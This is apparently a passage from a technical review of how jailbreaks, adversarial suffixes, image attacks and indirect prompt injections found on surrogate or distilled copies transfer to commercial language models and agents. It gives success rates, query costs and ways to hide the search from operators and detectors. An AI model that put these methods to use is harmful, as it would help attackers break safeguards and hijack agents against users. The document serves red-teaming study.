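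The researchers estimate that the German data could have cost as little as $10 if the attacker rented the cheapest cloud machines and had them submit sentences to a free demonstration page. At five seconds per sentence, the job takes 6,207 machine-hours, or more than eight months on one machine, so an attacker would use many at once. A limit on free queries would prevent this, but many such pages had none at the time. Through the paid interfaces, the same data would have cost about $6,000 from Bing or $12,803 from Google. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

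Wallace and colleagues then used the copies' gradients to search for four kinds of error:

- A targeted flip changes a few words of the input so that one chosen word in the translation becomes another. In one example, a small change to a plea for help in dangerous heat made Google give the temperature as 22 °C.
- Malicious nonsense is gibberish that the service translates into a fluent threat or obscenity.
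- A universal trigger is a phrase that ruins the translation of whatever sentence it follows.
- A suffix dropper is a phrase that disappears from the translation along with all the text after it.

They tested the first two on 200 sentences. For the flips, they tried to turn a random word in the translation into its opposite.

| Service | BLEU, service / copy | Inter-system BLEU | Flips that transferred (%) | Nonsense that transferred (%) |
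|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 / 31.5 | 65.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Bing | 32.9 / 32.4 | 67.7 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Systran | 27.8 / 27.6 | 69.0 | 23.0 | 11.0 |

These rates count only attacks that had already worked on the copy. Flips worked on the copies for 77.0 to 87.5 per cent of sentences, so an attacker would have succeeded on the live service for about 19 per cent of all sentences with Google, 18 per cent with Systran and 10 per cent with Bing. The rates are much lower than for handwritten digits, but the task is also harder, because a flip has to produce one particular wrong word, while any of nine wrong answers counts as a success against a digit classifier. The table shows no sign that the copy with the highest inter-system BLEU produces the most transferable attacks, though it covers only three services.

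The two universal attacks did better, although the researchers tried each on only one service. With the trigger added, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its own translations of the unaltered sentences. With random text of the same length instead, the score was about 60. With the suffix dropper, Bing left out the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. These two attacks are the closest to a prompt injection, because they have to work next to text that the attacker did not write. But each figure comes from a single phrase, so it doesn't show how often a search on a copy would find one that works so well.

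Wallace and colleagues also tested how much copying the target helped, which the work on text classifiers had not done. They trained a similar model on public human translations instead of Google's output and searched it for attacks in the same way. These attacks transferred to Google 8.8 per cent of the time, about half as often as attacks from the copy. In their local German-to-English test, nonsense attacks transferred from a copy to its target 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11.5 per cent between two models trained on separate halves of the data. These results suggest that copying the target made attacks two to three times as likely to transfer, but that an attacker without a copy would still have succeeded sometimes. The researchers reported the attacks to the three companies, along with a defence that alters translations to mislead copiers.

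### Conditions that chat models do not share

These experiments show that an imperfect copy made only from a target's answers can be good enough to prepare attacks on a live commercial service. But the copy and the target always shared one narrow task, which makes copying easier. The attacker could query the target with the same general kind of text they later wanted to alter, and the altered text stayed similar, as when typing errors were added to a review. But a jailbreak may look nothing like the prompts used to distil a chat model. Krishna and colleagues found low agreement between copy and target on nonsense questions, which is a reason to expect worse transfer in that case, although they used a much smaller model and tested no attacks.

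The experiments also had a clear notion of error. A classifier that labels a 3 as an 8 is clearly wrong, but it is harder to judge whether a chat model has failed when it answers half of a forbidden request or gives confident nonsense. This ambiguity affects attackers as well as researchers, because a search on the copy needs a score to optimize, and an answer that looks compliant may score highly even if it contains nothing useful. The classifiers and translators also processed only the submitted text, without the system prompt and earlier conversation that a chat product's model receives along with a message.

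In most of the text-classifier experiments, the target and the copy started from the same public weights. The results of He and colleagues suggest that this shared starting point could matter a lot. An attacker can arrange it only if the target chat product is built on an open-weight model, and has to identify that model first.

The filter that decides whether to block a message is the part of a chat product most like these older targets. It has one task and very few possible answers, and letting a harmful message through is plainly an error. Dai and colleagues copied a hate-speech classifier, among other targets, and after 574 queries the copy agreed with the original on 81 per cent of test messages. They did not then attack the classifier. A filter inside a chat product would be harder for an outsider to copy than a classifier with its own interface, because when a request fails, it may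 be unclear whether the filter blocked it or the model refused.

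## Experiments with jailbreaks found on surrogate language models

An attacker who wants to jailbreak a chat model can often start with a public surrogate, so distilling a copy is only worthwhile if attacks found on the copy transfer more often. The closed models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks work on current models.

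### Public surrogates

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a suffix, a short string added after a forbidden request to make a model answer it. The researchers used gradients to look for suffixes that made the surrogate begin by agreeing, since a model that has started to agree will usually go on to answer. They ran the search on two sizes of Vicuna, a public chat model, and in one case also on two sizes of Guanaco, another public model. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 forbidden requests.

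| Target | Request alone (%) | Suffix from Vicuna (%) | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco (%) | Any of four suffixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column shows how much an attacker gains from a few extra attempts. The figures for PaLM-2 are not quite comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight of its answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. Other parts of the paper give slightly different rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

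Vicuna was partly a shadow model of GPT-3.5, though not by design, because its developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest that this helped the attack on the GPT models, and that Claude 2 may therefore look more robust than it was. The results fit this idea only loosely, because although GPT-3.5 was the easiest target, adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate for Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent, and the suffixes also worked fairly often on PaLM-2. The proposed test was to distil Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and see whether attacks on them improved.

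The researchers also noticed that a suffix's success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall. This would happen if the search first found weaknesses that many models share and later exploited quirks of the particular surrogates.

### Attempts to reproduce broad transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the same kind of search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers and measured how much the suffixes raised the attack success rate. The suffixes transferred inconsistently. Those found on the Vicuna and Guanaco models worked to some extent on a few others, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but not on OpenChat-3.5-7B.

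Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training, in which the developer rewards the answers that people prefer. These models came from three families, and in each family at least one model had an average increase of zero. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Since GPT-3.5 Turbo had also gone through preference training, that training can't fully explain the lack of transfer to other models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which might explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception.

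Part of the failure happened in the search on the surrogate, before any transfer. When Meade and colleagues searched directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffixes raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes found on the 7B and 13B versions together, two produced no harmful answers from either. An attacker's overall chance of success is the chance that the search succeeds on the surrogate multiplied by the chance that the result transfers, and here the first was already small. Zou and colleagues had far more success against Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a single suffix worked on 84 per cent of new requests. The two groups used different judges and test requests, which may explain some of the gap.

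Meade and colleagues claim only that this search doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. The journal version has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), and its abstract describes transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

### Images

Transfer was even rarer when the attack was an image. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models that take images and text as input. They adjusted an image until the model would answer whatever harmful request came with it. This always worked on the model they attacked but almost never on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image adjusted against eight models at once broke all eight in about as many steps as it took to break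 one, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

An image gives an attacker many thousands of values to change, which may be enough to exploit a separate flaw in each of eight models without relying on anything they share with a ninth. If so, such images would resemble the "bugs" that Crawford and colleagues found in image classifiers. This is a guess, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they lack a clear explanation.

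Image jailbreaks did transfer between models that were nearly the same. Four models had identical starting weights, and three of them had trained on everything the first had plus some extra data. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for how harmful and helpful they were. An image made for the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first model. Images made using up to eight close relatives of the target came near the highest possible score on most targets. However, nothing transferred to one target that had the same starting weights but was trained in two stages.

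This matters to someone who has stolen a model's weights if the operator then trains the model further. Schaeffer and colleagues made an attack image using a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried the image on later versions of that model. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40 per cent, not much higher than the roughly 30 per cent without an attack. Frequent updates may therefore make prepared image attacks less effective, although many product updates will change a model less than tripling a stage of training does, and text attacks may last longer.

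A distilled student model usually starts from different weights than its target, so it resembles the target much less than these related models do. If text jailbreaks required as much similarity between surrogate and target as image jailbreaks do, distillation would be nearly useless to an attacker.

### Copies trained on harmless answers

*Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a test close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed. The researchers' method, ShadowBreak, trains a copy without asking the target for anything forbidden. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 20,000 everyday instructions from a public dataset, only 78 of which a classifier marked as harmful, and trained a local Llama 3 8B Instruct on the answers. They then searched for suffixes on this copy and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

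The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection of forbidden requests that Zou and colleagues introduced. The attack succeeded on 92 per cent of the requests with the copying step and on none without it. An attack counted as successful if at least one of three attempts produced an answer that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

Mu and colleagues compared this with PAIR, an online search in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts. They also tested a smaller copy, trained on 1,000 answers, with a search that evolves existing human-written jailbreaks. They ran all the queries through Prompt Guard, a jailbreak detector from Meta, to estimate what an operator might notice.

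| Per forbidden request | Copy from 20,000 answers, suffix search | Copy from 1,000 answers, evolved jailbreaks | Online search (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless queries | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Attack queries | 3 | 3 | 140.4 |
| Queries flagged | 3.1 | 1.5 | 27.4 |
| Success (%) | 92 | 80 | 84 |

The figure of 400 is the 20,000 harmless queries divided by the 50 requests. The larger copy and its attacks took about 20,150 queries, compared with about 7,000 for PAIR's online search. ShadowBreak's advantage was that most of its queries looked ordinary. Prompt Guard flagged about 155 of them, against about 1,370 for PAIR. The number of harmless queries also doesn't grow with the number of forbidden requests, so if the other figures stayed the same, an attacker with more than about 146 forbidden requests would send fewer queries with the copy than with PAIR. The comparison may be a little unfair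 to PAIR, because Mu and colleagues ran it with a small model as the attacker.

Prompt Guard flagged practically every finished prompt that contained a suffix, so an operator who used it to block prompts would have stopped nearly all of these attacks. It flagged only half of the evolved jailbreaks, which read more like ordinary text. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method hides the search for a jailbreak but not the final prompt.

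### How much the copying contributed

The copy was less important than the rise from 0 to 92 per cent suggests. Mu and colleagues also tried other starting models and other training data, and scored each attack on both the local model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Local model | Answers it trained on | Success on the local model (%) | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | none | 0 | 0 |
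| Llama 3 8B Instruct | the dataset's own | 100 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100 | 92 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100 | 0 |
| GPT2-XL | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 96 | 0 |

The search failed to break even the local model when that model was the untrained Llama 3 8B Instruct. The attacker therefore had no working suffix to transfer, and the baseline of 0 per cent is not evidence of how well one would have transferred. The second row appears to be a useful control, in which the local model was trained on the same instructions but with the answers that came with the dataset. This made the local model breakable, and half of the requests then succeeded on the target. On this reading, using GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers raised the rate from 50 to 92 per cent, which is a large gain but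 smaller than the factor of two to three that Wallace and colleagues had found for translation systems.

The lower four rows are the most discouraging for an attacker because nothing transferred, even though each copy had trained on the same answers from the target and the attacks succeeded on at least 96 per cent of requests locally. The attacker could not have predicted this failure from the local results. The zero for Vicuna also counts somewhat against the theory that its training on ChatGPT's answers makes it a good surrogate for GPT-3.5, although the target was a newer version than the one in the 2023 experiment.

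These figures probably depend a good deal on luck. Each run of the suffix search produced one suffix for all the requests, and there were three runs, so each percentage is based on three suffixes. With the same 20,000 answers, a different training method gave 0 per cent instead of 92, but with only 1,000 answers it gave 66 per cent. The searches also seem to have used 25 of the 50 test requests. Even if all of those succeeded, a 92 per cent success rate means the suffixes worked on at least 21 of the other 25, so they did generalise to new requests.

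GPT-4o mini, a newer target, was much harder to break. The suffix attack succeeded on only one of the 50 AdvBench requests (2 per cent). Evolved jailbreaks from the original local model succeeded on 30 per cent, and those from the copy on 50 per cent. Mu and colleagues also used 60 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with more specific and realistic requests. On these, no version of the main method succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time against GPT-4o mini, and the alternative training method reached 10 per cent at best.

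A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a feature that let the user write the first words of the model's answer. With the default system prompt, this alone never worked. It succeeded 6 per cent of the time when combined with evolved jailbreaks from the original local model, and 26 per cent when the jailbreaks came from a copy trained on 1,000 of Claude's answers. Without a system prompt, these rates rose to 38 and 52 per cent. Removing the system prompt therefore raised the success rate more than using the copy did.

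### Similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether one can predict which pairs of models will share jailbreaks. They took 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and drew ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counts as a success if the highest score is at least 0.5.

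To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used their internal representations of 10,000 harmless prompts. A representation is a long list of numbers that a model computes from its input, and prompts that a model treats as similar have lists that lie close together. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that lay nearest in one model and the 100 that lay nearest in the other. The similarity of the models is the number of neighbour links that both have, divided by the number that at least one has. If two models share an average of *s* neighbours per prompt, this comes to

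*s* / (200 − *s*)

A similarity of 0.28 therefore means about 44 shared neighbours out of 100, and 0.42 means about 59. The measure works for models whose representations differ in length, and it needs no harmful prompts. But like gradient alignment, it requires access to the target's internals.

The other measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target had a higher strength on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well an attacker could choose which prompts to send, but not how many of them would work. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts broke the target, the AUROC would still be 1 as long as those ten were the strongest on the source.

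Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, none with high similarity had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which they take as a sign that the relation strengthens with scale. But there were only six such models, and three were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

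### Raising similarity by distillation

This correlation could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity themselves. They distilled three students, each from a teacher in a different family: Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B. Each student trained once on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with the Gemma teacher and by between 0.10 and 0.12 with the other two.

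Transfer to the teacher also rose, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new suffixes that the researchers searched for on each student before and after distillation. They compared only prompts that worked well on the student, which avoids the main problem with ShadowBreak's baseline, where the untrained local model had never been jailbroken.

Similarity rose steeply at the start of training and levelled off well before the student had seen all the answers. A fraction of the 52,000 answers would probably have produced most of the increase, so a generous limit on queries might not prevent copying. Transfer, however, did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer of each model.

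Distillation within a family, such as from a larger Llama 3 model into a smaller one, hardly changed the similarity between the models. Models in a family often share training data, and developers sometimes distil the small ones from the large ones, so further distillation may add little. An attacker might therefore do about as well with a public model from the target's family as with a distilled copy of the target. Distillation would be most useful against a closed model with no closely related public models.

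Angell and colleagues conclude that similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer. Their distillation experiment is good evidence that distillation increases transfer between open models, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes a student's style and perhaps how firmly it refuses. A stricter test would train the same student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original teacher rose less. Chlenski and colleagues also give reason for caution, because they found that models' representations can shift by similar amounts without agreeing on yes or no. Two models could have many neighbours in common and still differ in what makes them refuse.

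### Copies that have lost the safeguards

Training a student only on harmless answers gives it no examples of the target refusing. It can also weaken the student's existing tendency to refuse, as it did with Llama 3 8B Instruct in the ShadowBreak experiments. Angell and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, a medical model, by sending it 48,000 medical questions and training a Llama 3 8B model on 25,000 of the answers. They put the cost at about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the copy, Meditron and the original Llama model. Llama Guard labelled 86 per cent of the copy's answers unsafe, compared with 66 per cent of Meditron's and 46 per cent of the original Llama's. On 5,000 machine-written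 harmful prompts, the figures were about 65, 49 and 48 per cent respectively.

Jahan and Sun are mainly worried that people will use such copies to get dangerous medical advice. If a copy complies with everything, an attacker who wants to break the original learns nothing from its compliance about how the original will respond. The attacker's search for a working prompt may also stop too early, at one that would never have overcome a real refusal. That could be why Mu and colleagues' attacks on the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no safety training to overcome, worked every time but never transferred.

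In the medical study, the target gave unsafe answers to 33 of the 50 requests and the copy to 43. Their safety verdicts differed on ten requests, so all 33 were among the copy's 43. Sending the target only the requests that had worked on the copy would have succeeded 77 per cent of the time (33 of 43), compared with 66 per cent for sending all 50. The untrained Llama model gave unsafe answers to 23 requests and its verdicts differed from the target's on 16, so 20 of its 23 (87 per cent) also worked on the target. The untrained model was, if anything, the better guide, but the numbers are too small to make much of the difference, and these were plain requests with no attack attached.

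Jahan and Sun tested whether attacks transfer from the target to the copy. They found 100 jailbreaks on the target, and all 100 worked on the copy. This is not surprising, since the copy already gave unsafe answers to most harmful requests, and it is not evidence that attacks found on the copy would work on the target.

The measurements also have problems. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the copy's answers to ordinary medical questions were less like the target's than the untrained model's were (0.416 against 0.495), though by another they were slightly more alike. The copy may therefore not have been very faithful. The study also reports that the target gave a substantive answer to only 14 per cent of the harmful requests, or 7 out of 50, but counts 33 of its answers as unsafe. At least 26 of those must have been refusals or evasions, unless the count of refusals is wrong. If the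 judge did mistake refusals for unsafe answers, the target was safer than it appears and the gap between it and the copy was wider.

A copy that still refuses plain requests can mislead an attacker. Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model partly on the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests, this copy gave harmful answers only 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the original. But models that had learned safety only from example answers, a group that includes this copy, were highly susceptible to adversarial suffixes, while the original was very hard to break. An attacker who checked the copy only with ordinary harmful requests would not have noticed this difference.

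An attacker could try to copy the target's refusals as well, by including harmful requests in the training queries. Mu and colleagues trained one copy on 1,000 answers, 228 of them to openly harmful instructions, and another on 1,000 almost entirely harmless answers. The suffix attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 70 per cent of AdvBench requests with the first copy and 46 per cent with the second. On StrongREJECT, the rates were 68 and 22 per cent. However, training the first copy meant sending the target harmful queries, which the method was designed to avoid. Including these queries did not consistently improve the evolved jailbreaks.

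### What counts as a success

All these rates depend on a judge, and a weak judge can make transfer look much more common than it is. The simplest judges search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count it as a success if they find none, even if it misunderstands the request, changes the subject or gives useless instructions. Mu and colleagues note that a small difference in how "I'm sorry" is encoded can hide a refusal from such a judge.

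Mu and colleagues scored their results both by matching phrases and with the classifier Llama Guard 3, and the two often disagreed. When they sent GPT-4o mini the plain StrongREJECT requests, without an attack, phrase matching gave a 12 per cent success rate and Llama Guard 3 gave zero. With suffixes from the original local model, the rates were 18 per cent and zero. Someone using only phrase matching could have reported that nearly a fifth of the attacks transferred. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching gave the lower rate, 52 per cent against 92 per cent from Llama Guard 3, perhaps because some answers apologised and then complied, or because the classifier labelled some refusals harmful. Finding out would require reading the answers.

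Judge errors matter most when transfer is rare. Suppose an attack really works on a share *t* of requests, and the judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failures. The measured rate is then

*t* + (1 − *t*) *f*

If a judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of failed answers, a true transfer rate of 80 per cent is measured as 82 per cent, which is a harmless error. A true rate of 2 per cent is measured as 11.8 per cent, so most of the apparent transfer comes from judging errors. Repeated sampling makes this worse. If a judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of failed answers and a researcher counts an attack as successful when any of ten answers passes, about 18 per cent of failed attacks will count as successes, assuming the errors are independent.

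Meade and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the rate they measured without a suffix, so that answers the judge would have accepted anyway did not count. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges substantially overestimated transfer because they accepted answers that contained nothing harmful. They therefore chose the StrongREJECT judge, which also scores whether an answer is of any use to the person asking. Their success measure takes the best of ten scores, so it is still sensitive to occasional errors by the judge.

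The choice of requests has a similar effect. Mu and colleagues complain that some AdvBench requests are vague or impossible to answer properly, such as a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. A model can comply with such a request without revealing anything dangerous, and a judge may still count the response as a successful jailbreak. The requests in StrongREJECT are for specific information, which may be one reason GPT-4o mini looked so much safer on it.

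An attacker who searches for jailbreaks with a weak judge will waste their few attempts at the target on prompts that never worked, even on the surrogate. Prompt injections are often easier to score because a successful one tends to produce a visible action, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

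## Experiments with prompt injections found on surrogate language models

Someone who searches for a jailbreak writes the request and usually most of what the model reads. The author of an indirect prompt injection writes only one web page, email or review, and the model reads it together with a system prompt, a user's request, other documents and tool outputs, most of which the attacker cannot see. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, points out that attackers also don't control whether or when an agent reads the planted text.

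An injection prepared on a surrogate can fail because the target is a different model or because the real context differs from the one the attacker practised with. Stealing the weights solves only the first problem. Each case in *Beyond Instruction Override* fits the tools and records of one simulated environment, so an attacker would have to redesign it for a real deployment even if that deployment ran the same model.

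### Averaging over simulated contexts

Suppose the owner of a web page wants every summary of it to include the word "marigold". They run a surrogate as the summariser, invent instructions that an operator might have given it, and add other pages that it might read at the same time. They then try two hidden texts and record the probability that the summary includes the word with each.

| Simulated context | Text A | Text B |
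|---|---|---|
| The page alone | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The page after two others | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The page before five others | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Average probability | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average loss | 1.61 | 0.69 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a context in which the text almost certainly fails adds a lot to the average loss. A search that used only the first context would choose text A, while a search for the lowest average loss would choose text B. If the three contexts were equally common in practice, text A would succeed more often, but text B is the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't trust the simulation.

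In general, the attacker looks for the text *x* that minimises

*L*(*x*) = E[ −log *P*(*y* | *c*(*x*)) ]

where *y* is the output the attacker wants, *c*(*x*) is a context with *x* planted in it, *P* is the surrogate's probability, and E is the average over simulated contexts. The attacker can only estimate this average, because there are far too many contexts to try. Ten documents alone can appear in 3,628,800 different orders.

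### Adding more surrogates

*ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) applied this objective to models that read material from many sources at once. The models summarised 100 customer reviews, summarised six news articles or answered a question from ten passages. The attacker controlled a single review, article or passage and tried to make the model output a fixed sentence, such as one calling the product useless. The attacker used GPT-4o to make up the operator's instruction and the other documents from general information about the task. The search repeatedly shuffled some of these documents together with the planted text, and averaged each promising candidate's loss over several rounds because a single shuffle gives a noisy estimate.

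The researchers first ran the search directly on seven open models. On average, the planted text succeeded 98.7 to 99.6 per cent of the time, depending on the task. For the reviews, the search had used groups of only ten documents, nearly all of them invented, but the text still worked among 100 real reviews. It also worked 97.1 per cent of the time on products not used in the search. A rough simulation was therefore enough, at least for making an open model without tools produce a fixed sentence.

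Shuffling the documents contributed less to success than the search procedure did. Average success was still between 85 and 91 per cent when the documents stayed in one fixed order throughout the search, but it fell to between 28 and 62 per cent with shuffled documents and a standard gradient search.

Wang and colleagues then tested injections on models they had not used in the search. They call the models used in the search "shadow LLMs", but these were public surrogates, not copies of the target. They started with Llama-3-8B and added Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, in that order.

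| Number of surrogates | Success on Llama 4 Scout (%) | Success on Qwen3-4B (%) | Success on GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 56.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 24.0 |

The attack's success rate on Falcon3-7B, before that model joined the surrogates, rose from zero with one surrogate to 95.6 per cent with four. More surrogates generally helped, but adding Mistral-7B made the attack on Llama 4 Scout much less successful. Because the researchers added the models in only one order, the rise to 24 per cent on GPT-4o could be due to having five surrogates or to something about Falcon3-7B. Luck may also have had a large effect on these figures, since the default setting produces one planted text for ten tasks.

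Another version of the attack queried GPT-4o itself during the search. At the time, GPT-4o's interface returned the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position in its answer. The researchers used these to score candidates and relied on the surrogates for the other steps. Success rose from 24.0 to 95.2 per cent, but the attack took about 120,000 queries. At the limit of one query per minute in OWASP's example, that would take 83 days and leave a long record in the target's logs.

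The texts refined on GPT-4o also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.3 per cent of the time. Google would have seen only the finished attack, while OpenAI would have had the record of the search. An attacker can therefore use another company's closed model to hide the search from the target's operator, but that other company can still see it.

### Injections against agents

Getting an agent to take a particular action is harder than getting a summariser to output a fixed sentence, because the agent has to call the right tool with the right arguments. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested such attacks in AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle office files and email, banking, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each of these four domains, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four attacker goals,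 for a total of 80 pairs. An attack counted as successful if the software found that the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email or transferring money.

They compared the gradient search of Zou and colleagues with TAP, a relative of the online search PAIR. In TAP, the attacking model sees the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Each method had a version that fitted an injection to a single pair of tasks and a "universal" version that fitted one injection to 18 training pairs. They ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times.

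| Search | Success on Qwen3-4B (%) | Success on GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, one pair | 23.0 | below 1 |
| Gradient search, universal | 24.1 | below 1 |
| TAP, one pair | 44.6 | 4.5 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2 | 4.7 |

GPT-5's weights are not public, so the gradient-based attacks on it used injections found on open models. TAP searched for injections on GPT-5 itself. GPT-5 resisted most attacks, but the universal version of TAP succeeded at least once on 30.0 per cent of the task pairs.

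Universal injections worked as well as those fitted to a single pair. Hofer and colleagues suggest that this may be because using many tasks helps the search avoid dead ends. They also point out that the agent's context already contains the names of its tools and the format for calling them. The injection only has to get the model to use this information, so the attacker can leave out many details that would differ between systems.

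The researchers left travel bookings out of the training pairs. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP injections still did almost as well on travel as on the other domains, but on the stronger GPT-5 they never succeeded on travel. An attacker targeting a strong model may therefore need to simulate roughly the same kind of product as the one they plan to attack.

TAP scored its candidates unreliably during the search, although a finished attack was easy to check. It used GPT-5-mini to judge the agent's first response and gave credit for partial progress. Of the attempts that GPT-5-mini counted as successful, only 52.3 per cent had actually succeeded on Qwen3-4B and 29.4 per cent on GPT-5. A better judge might have made the attacks more successful.

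### How much gradients help

Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of the gradient search that chose replacement tokens at random. On Qwen3-4B, in the Slack and office domains, the random version succeeded about 33 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the gradient version. It succeeded at least once on about 67 per cent of the task pairs, compared with about 50 per cent. But the random version still scored each candidate with the model's loss, so it needed the probabilities that Qwen3-4B gave to the desired output, which many closed services do not provide.

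TAP needed neither gradients nor probabilities, and it was faster. It took about 0.6 hours to search for one pair, compared with 1.5 for the gradient search, and 2.4 hours for a universal search, compared with 21.9. These results don't show the tenfold saving that an attacker with full knowledge of the model would have under OWASP's rule of thumb. If they hold for other models, white-box access to a copy helps less in preparing prompt injections than OWASP assumes in its scenario.

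An attacker could still run TAP on the copy, unseen and without limits, using only the copy's answers. Success would then depend mainly on whether the copy responds to injections as the target does, and access to the copy's gradients would help little.

The choice of model to write the injections made a larger difference than gradients did. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 in this role raised the success rate of universal TAP from 10.7 to 45.2 per cent against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4 to 4.7 per cent against GPT-5. An attacker can rent such a model without copying anything, but the provider may notice the search, and the model may refuse to help. In some runs, the attacking model wrote an injection that included a warning to the agent not to trust the injection.

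However, Hofer and colleagues attribute the weak results of their gradient search to its instability with a reasonable amount of computing, and they compared it with random choice on only one small model. *ObliInjection* used gradients in its search and nearly always succeeded on open models, so a better procedure may make gradients more useful. But Wang and colleagues didn't test their procedure with random replacements, so it's unclear how much the gradients contributed. Hofer and colleagues also cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who found gradient methods the least effective of several kinds of search on AgentDojo.

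### From weak models to strong ones

To measure transfer between models, Hofer and colleagues took injections that the gradient search had found on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and included only injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once.

| Target | Fitted to one pair (%) | Universal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
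| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Within the Qwen family, the injections transferred substantially even to a model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. On Qwen3-32B, the universal injections kept about three-quarters of the success rate they had on the surrogate, while the injections fitted to one pair kept about two-fifths. Averaging over many contexts may therefore help an injection keep working when the model changes, as well as when the task changes.

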